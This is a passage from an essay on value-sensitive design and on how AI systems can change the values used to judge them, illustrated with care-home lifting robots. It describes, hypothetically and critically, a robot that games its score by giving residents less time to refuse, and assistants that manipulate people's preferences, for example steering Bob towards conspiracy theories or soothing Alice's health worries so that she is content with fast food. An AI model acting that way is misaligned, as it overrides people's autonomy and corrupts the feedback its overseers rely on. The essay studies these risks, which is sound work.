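Suppose the robot does all the lifts, carers have lost their skill, and human contact still has high importance. To test this scenario, we add up the numbers in each column for the three rows that apply. The robot column gives −2 + 1 = −1, which supports the robot doing all the lifts. The skill column gives −3 + 1 = −2, which supports the loss of skill. But the contact column gives −1 − 2 = −3, which supports low importance rather than high, so the scenario is inconsistent.

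Only two of the eight possible scenarios pass the test. In one, the robot does some lifts, carers keep their skill, and contact is very important. In the other, the robot does every lift, carers have lost their skill, and contact is not very important.

The result depends on the judgements. We assumed that people care less about contact once a robot does all the lifting, but they might start to miss it. If we change that judgement from −1 to +3, the contact column gives 3 − 2 = +1, so the scenario we rejected becomes consistent and the one with low importance fails. We can use the matrix to find which assumption to investigate, but not to determine which is right.

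De Wildt and Schweizer built a larger matrix about voice assistants such as Alexa to find out whether manufacturers would need to help owners tell visitors about the device and adjust its privacy settings. Its ten factors gave 5,184 possible scenarios, of which 12 were consistent. Privacy and owners' sense of responsibility towards visitors both had low importance where governments enforced privacy rules and high importance where enforcement was weak. De Wildt and Schweizer conclude that options for disclosure and privacy would be less critical if governments enforced the rules.

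That conclusion needs care because a value counts as important here when many problems are associated with it. By this definition, privacy has low importance when devices protect it well. In the scenarios with strong enforcement, manufacturers have already improved the privacy settings. If they took the low importance as a reason to remove those settings, the problems would presumably return.

De Wildt and Schweizer's other case was genetically altered mosquitoes, which could reduce malaria but might disturb ecosystems. None of the 36 consistent scenarios gave low importance to both public health and ecological stability, so the technology may well remain contested. They developed each matrix with one expert and present the method as a way to explain and discuss possible changes more than to predict them. The method can't produce a value that nobody put in the matrix, and it treats society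 roughly as one average person.

### Following a product after release

Some changes will surprise everybody, so designers also have to monitor systems in use. TU Delft describes how ride-hailing apps such as Uber contributed to violence against women, including sexual assault and murder. The companies eventually added better driver screening, an emergency button and a way to share trip details with trusted contacts. Society already valued women's safety, but designers had not seen that it was relevant to the app.

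*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) proposes extending value sensitive design to a product's whole life. A design team studies the context, identifies values, turns them into requirements and tests a prototype. It then releases the product in stages, as doctors test a new drug on gradually larger groups, and starts another round of design if an unexpected effect appears. The team could combine this process with surveys or a text-mining tool such as ValueMonitor, but analyzing texts alone would probably not reveal that a resident is frightened.

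Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the process with Corona Datenspende, a German app that collected health data from smartphones and watches to help track Covid-19. They applied the process only after the app's release. The health authorities had released the app directly because of the emergency, which they think may have been unwise. Some effects of such apps depend on behaviour. For example, a tracing app could make people feel safe enough to stop keeping their distance, and a purely technical test wouldn't reveal that.

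*Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* applies the same approach to care robots for older people, again as a worked case on paper. *Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025) goes further by treating every part of a project, including the values, as changeable. Its diagrams centre on an event, mark what changed around it, and help a team trace the causes. The diagrams could stop a care home from blaming the robot for a change that began with a staff shortage. The paper is a philosophical proposal, though, and doesn't show that teams using the method notice changes sooner or make better products.

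Monitoring also achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. A care home could decide, before buying the robots, who may suspend their use and what would justify it, such as a rise in the number of residents who refuse a transfer. By the time a problem appears, the home will have got used to the robots and will find it harder to set a strict standard.

### Systems that learn

A conventional lift keeps roughly the properties its designers gave it, but a learning system may not. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to pick out suspicious returns. To prevent discrimination, the designers leave out ethnicity and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still become biased as it learns from past decisions or from which investigations uncovered fraud. No designer chose this bias, and inspecting the network may not reveal it. Umbrello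 and van de Poel say such a system can "disembody" the values its designers built in.

A lifting robot could lose a value in a similar way. Suppose it keeps learning after release and gets a better score for faster transfers. It might learn that residents refuse less often when it gives them less time to answer. The monthly report would then show faster transfers and fewer refusals, which would look like an improvement, but residents would have lost much of their say in whether and when they move.

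Designers could put the three-second warning in a part of the program that learning can't alter. This protects the requirement against drift but makes the robot harder to adapt if residents later find the warning patronising. A sensible compromise is to let people change the rule through an open procedure, but never let the robot change it to improve its score.

Some researchers would rather give the system the ability to reason morally, so that it can work out what a value requires in a new situation. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that this may well produce more unintended consequences and leave people with less control. The objection is strongest where nobody can easily overrule the system. A system that only flagged a possible conflict between values would be less worrying than one that resolved it alone.

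### Why later approval is weak evidence

An AI system may change the values we use to check it, which we have so far assumed are fixed. Suppose a care home uses an AI planner that gives robots more and more of the work of lifting residents. Each year the manufacturer asks carers whether they like the arrangement and retrains the planner on their answers. After five years, nearly all the carers like it.

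An example with invented numbers shows how little carers' approval might prove. Suppose we start out thinking the change was equally likely to be good or bad. Carers have a 90% chance of approving of a good change and, if their values stayed the same, a 30% chance of approving of a bad one. Their approval then raises the probability that the change was good from 50% to 75%. But if the planner shifts carers' values so that they would approve of a bad change 80% of the time, their approval raises that probability only to 53%.

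Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before AI. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by Jon Elster, discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such a preference adaptive because it has adjusted, without any conscious decision, to what is available. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them to see it differently. Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction is a poor test of whether people have what they need.

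Carers who have never lifted anyone may be like the fox that stopped wanting the grapes it couldn't reach. AI makes this harder because it can influence what people want as well as limit their options. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference the system has induced differs from the flourishing that comes from an informed commitment, which a person endorses on reflection and remains free to revise.

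*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how a system designed to satisfy people's preferences could end up inducing new ones. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present preferences, but it changes him so that he scores each further one at +100. Over two steps, these scores cancel out. Over three or more, a system that maximises Bob's total score, judging each step by his preferences at the time, does best by changing his preferences.

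We can't tell from the arithmetic alone that the conversion is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence might look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. For example, an AI system might persuade a nervous resident to try physiotherapy, which the resident then enjoys. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at how the system changed the person's mind.

An assistant can also hold people's values back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person with values *V* and an assistant with an estimate *M* of those values. *E* stands for the values that would best fit current conditions. Leaving out the influence of other people and random variation, their equations are

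$$M_{t+1}=M_t+\lambda(V_t-M_t)$$

$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w(E_t-V_t)$$

The assistant learns about the person at rate λ and pulls the person towards its estimate with strength α. The person learns from experience at rate *w*. If conditions move by a steady amount *d* per step, and the person and the assistant eventually move at the same speed, the gaps between them settle at

$$V-M=\frac{d}{\lambda}\qquad E-V=\frac{d}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

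Take *d* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1, λ = 0.05 and α = 0.2. The person would lag behind conditions by 0.1 without the assistant's pull, but lags by 0.5 with it. The assistant is only 0.2 away from the person, and in this model people decide how much to use it based only on that distance. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust trap" for this situation, in which people keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them while both lag behind conditions.

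If the assistant learned ten times faster, the lag would fall to 0.14. This supports Tomašev and colleagues' case for assistants that adapt, but only when the assistant's influence pulls people towards their own past, as it does in the model. If the assistant instead pushed people towards values that were easier to satisfy, learning faster would help it keep their approval as their values changed. Fitting current conditions isn't always good, either. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that it is, and they acknowledge that people may sometimes have a duty to resist.

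### Whose judgement should count?

If people's approval after their values change is unreliable, we might judge the system by their earlier values instead. This removes the reward for making people easier to please. The best objection is that it can prevent them from learning. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that follows Charlie's initial preferences and therefore encourages unhealthy habits of thought that he would eventually have questioned. A machine that held the British farmer with the skipping cows to his old idea of a comfortable cow would also have served him badly.

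Later values draw on that kind of experience, but relying on them gives the system the most freedom to manufacture approval. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well. The assistant soothes her worries about her health instead, because that is easier, and she ends up satisfied with her fast food. Retraining at regular intervals may not help, because each new round starts from preferences that the last one influenced.

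Some writers combine the two. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues discuss, would give weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the system's own actions affect what the person will come to value. Carroll and colleagues consider a rule under which a system may influence a person only if every possible version of that person would prefer this to the system doing nothing. The rule would permit a robot that spares carers' backs without harming anything else they could come to value. But it would forbid an influence if even one version disagreed, and in Bob's case the system could do nothing.

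Informed reflection is a more attractive standard. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral judgements, which an AI system should follow, from changes it might ignore, such as those caused by someone no longer considering all the information. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, similarly want AI systems to keep changes in people's values coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and to ensure that people can endorse those changes themselves. But it is difficult to decide who has reflected well enough. If the manufacturer decides, it can dismiss its critics as uninformed. And if MacIntyre was right about internal goods, a carer who has never lifted a resident cannot learn what the experience was worth from information alone.

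One reason to keep the old practice available is Elster's argument that if people are free to do something and also free not to do it, and know this, necessity can't have shaped their wish to do it. A care home could apply this by training every carer to use a nurse-guided lift or an exoskeleton, and keeping some shifts on which they use one. The alternative to robots needn't be bare-handed lifting, which hurts backs. Studying homes without robots would also give researchers a better idea of how carers' values would have developed without them, though not necessarily of how those values ought to develop.

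The strongest objection is that an option can survive while losing what made it worth choosing. A mathematician is free to spend a year on a theorem that AI has already proved, but can no longer be the first to prove it. Skills also fade, and an employer under financial pressure may officially keep the old practice but stop using it. Some practices also don't deserve to survive. For example, nobody should keep hens in battery cages just so that farmers can compare the cages with newer methods.

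Where a practice is worth keeping, approval of the new way is more informative when it comes from people who still use both. Suppose carers who have only worked with the robot would approve of a bad change 80% of the time, while carers who regularly work both with and without it would do so 40% of the time. If the carers who work both ways still preferred the robot, the probability that the change was good would rise from 50% to 69%. The same preference among carers who have only worked with the robot would raise it to 53%.
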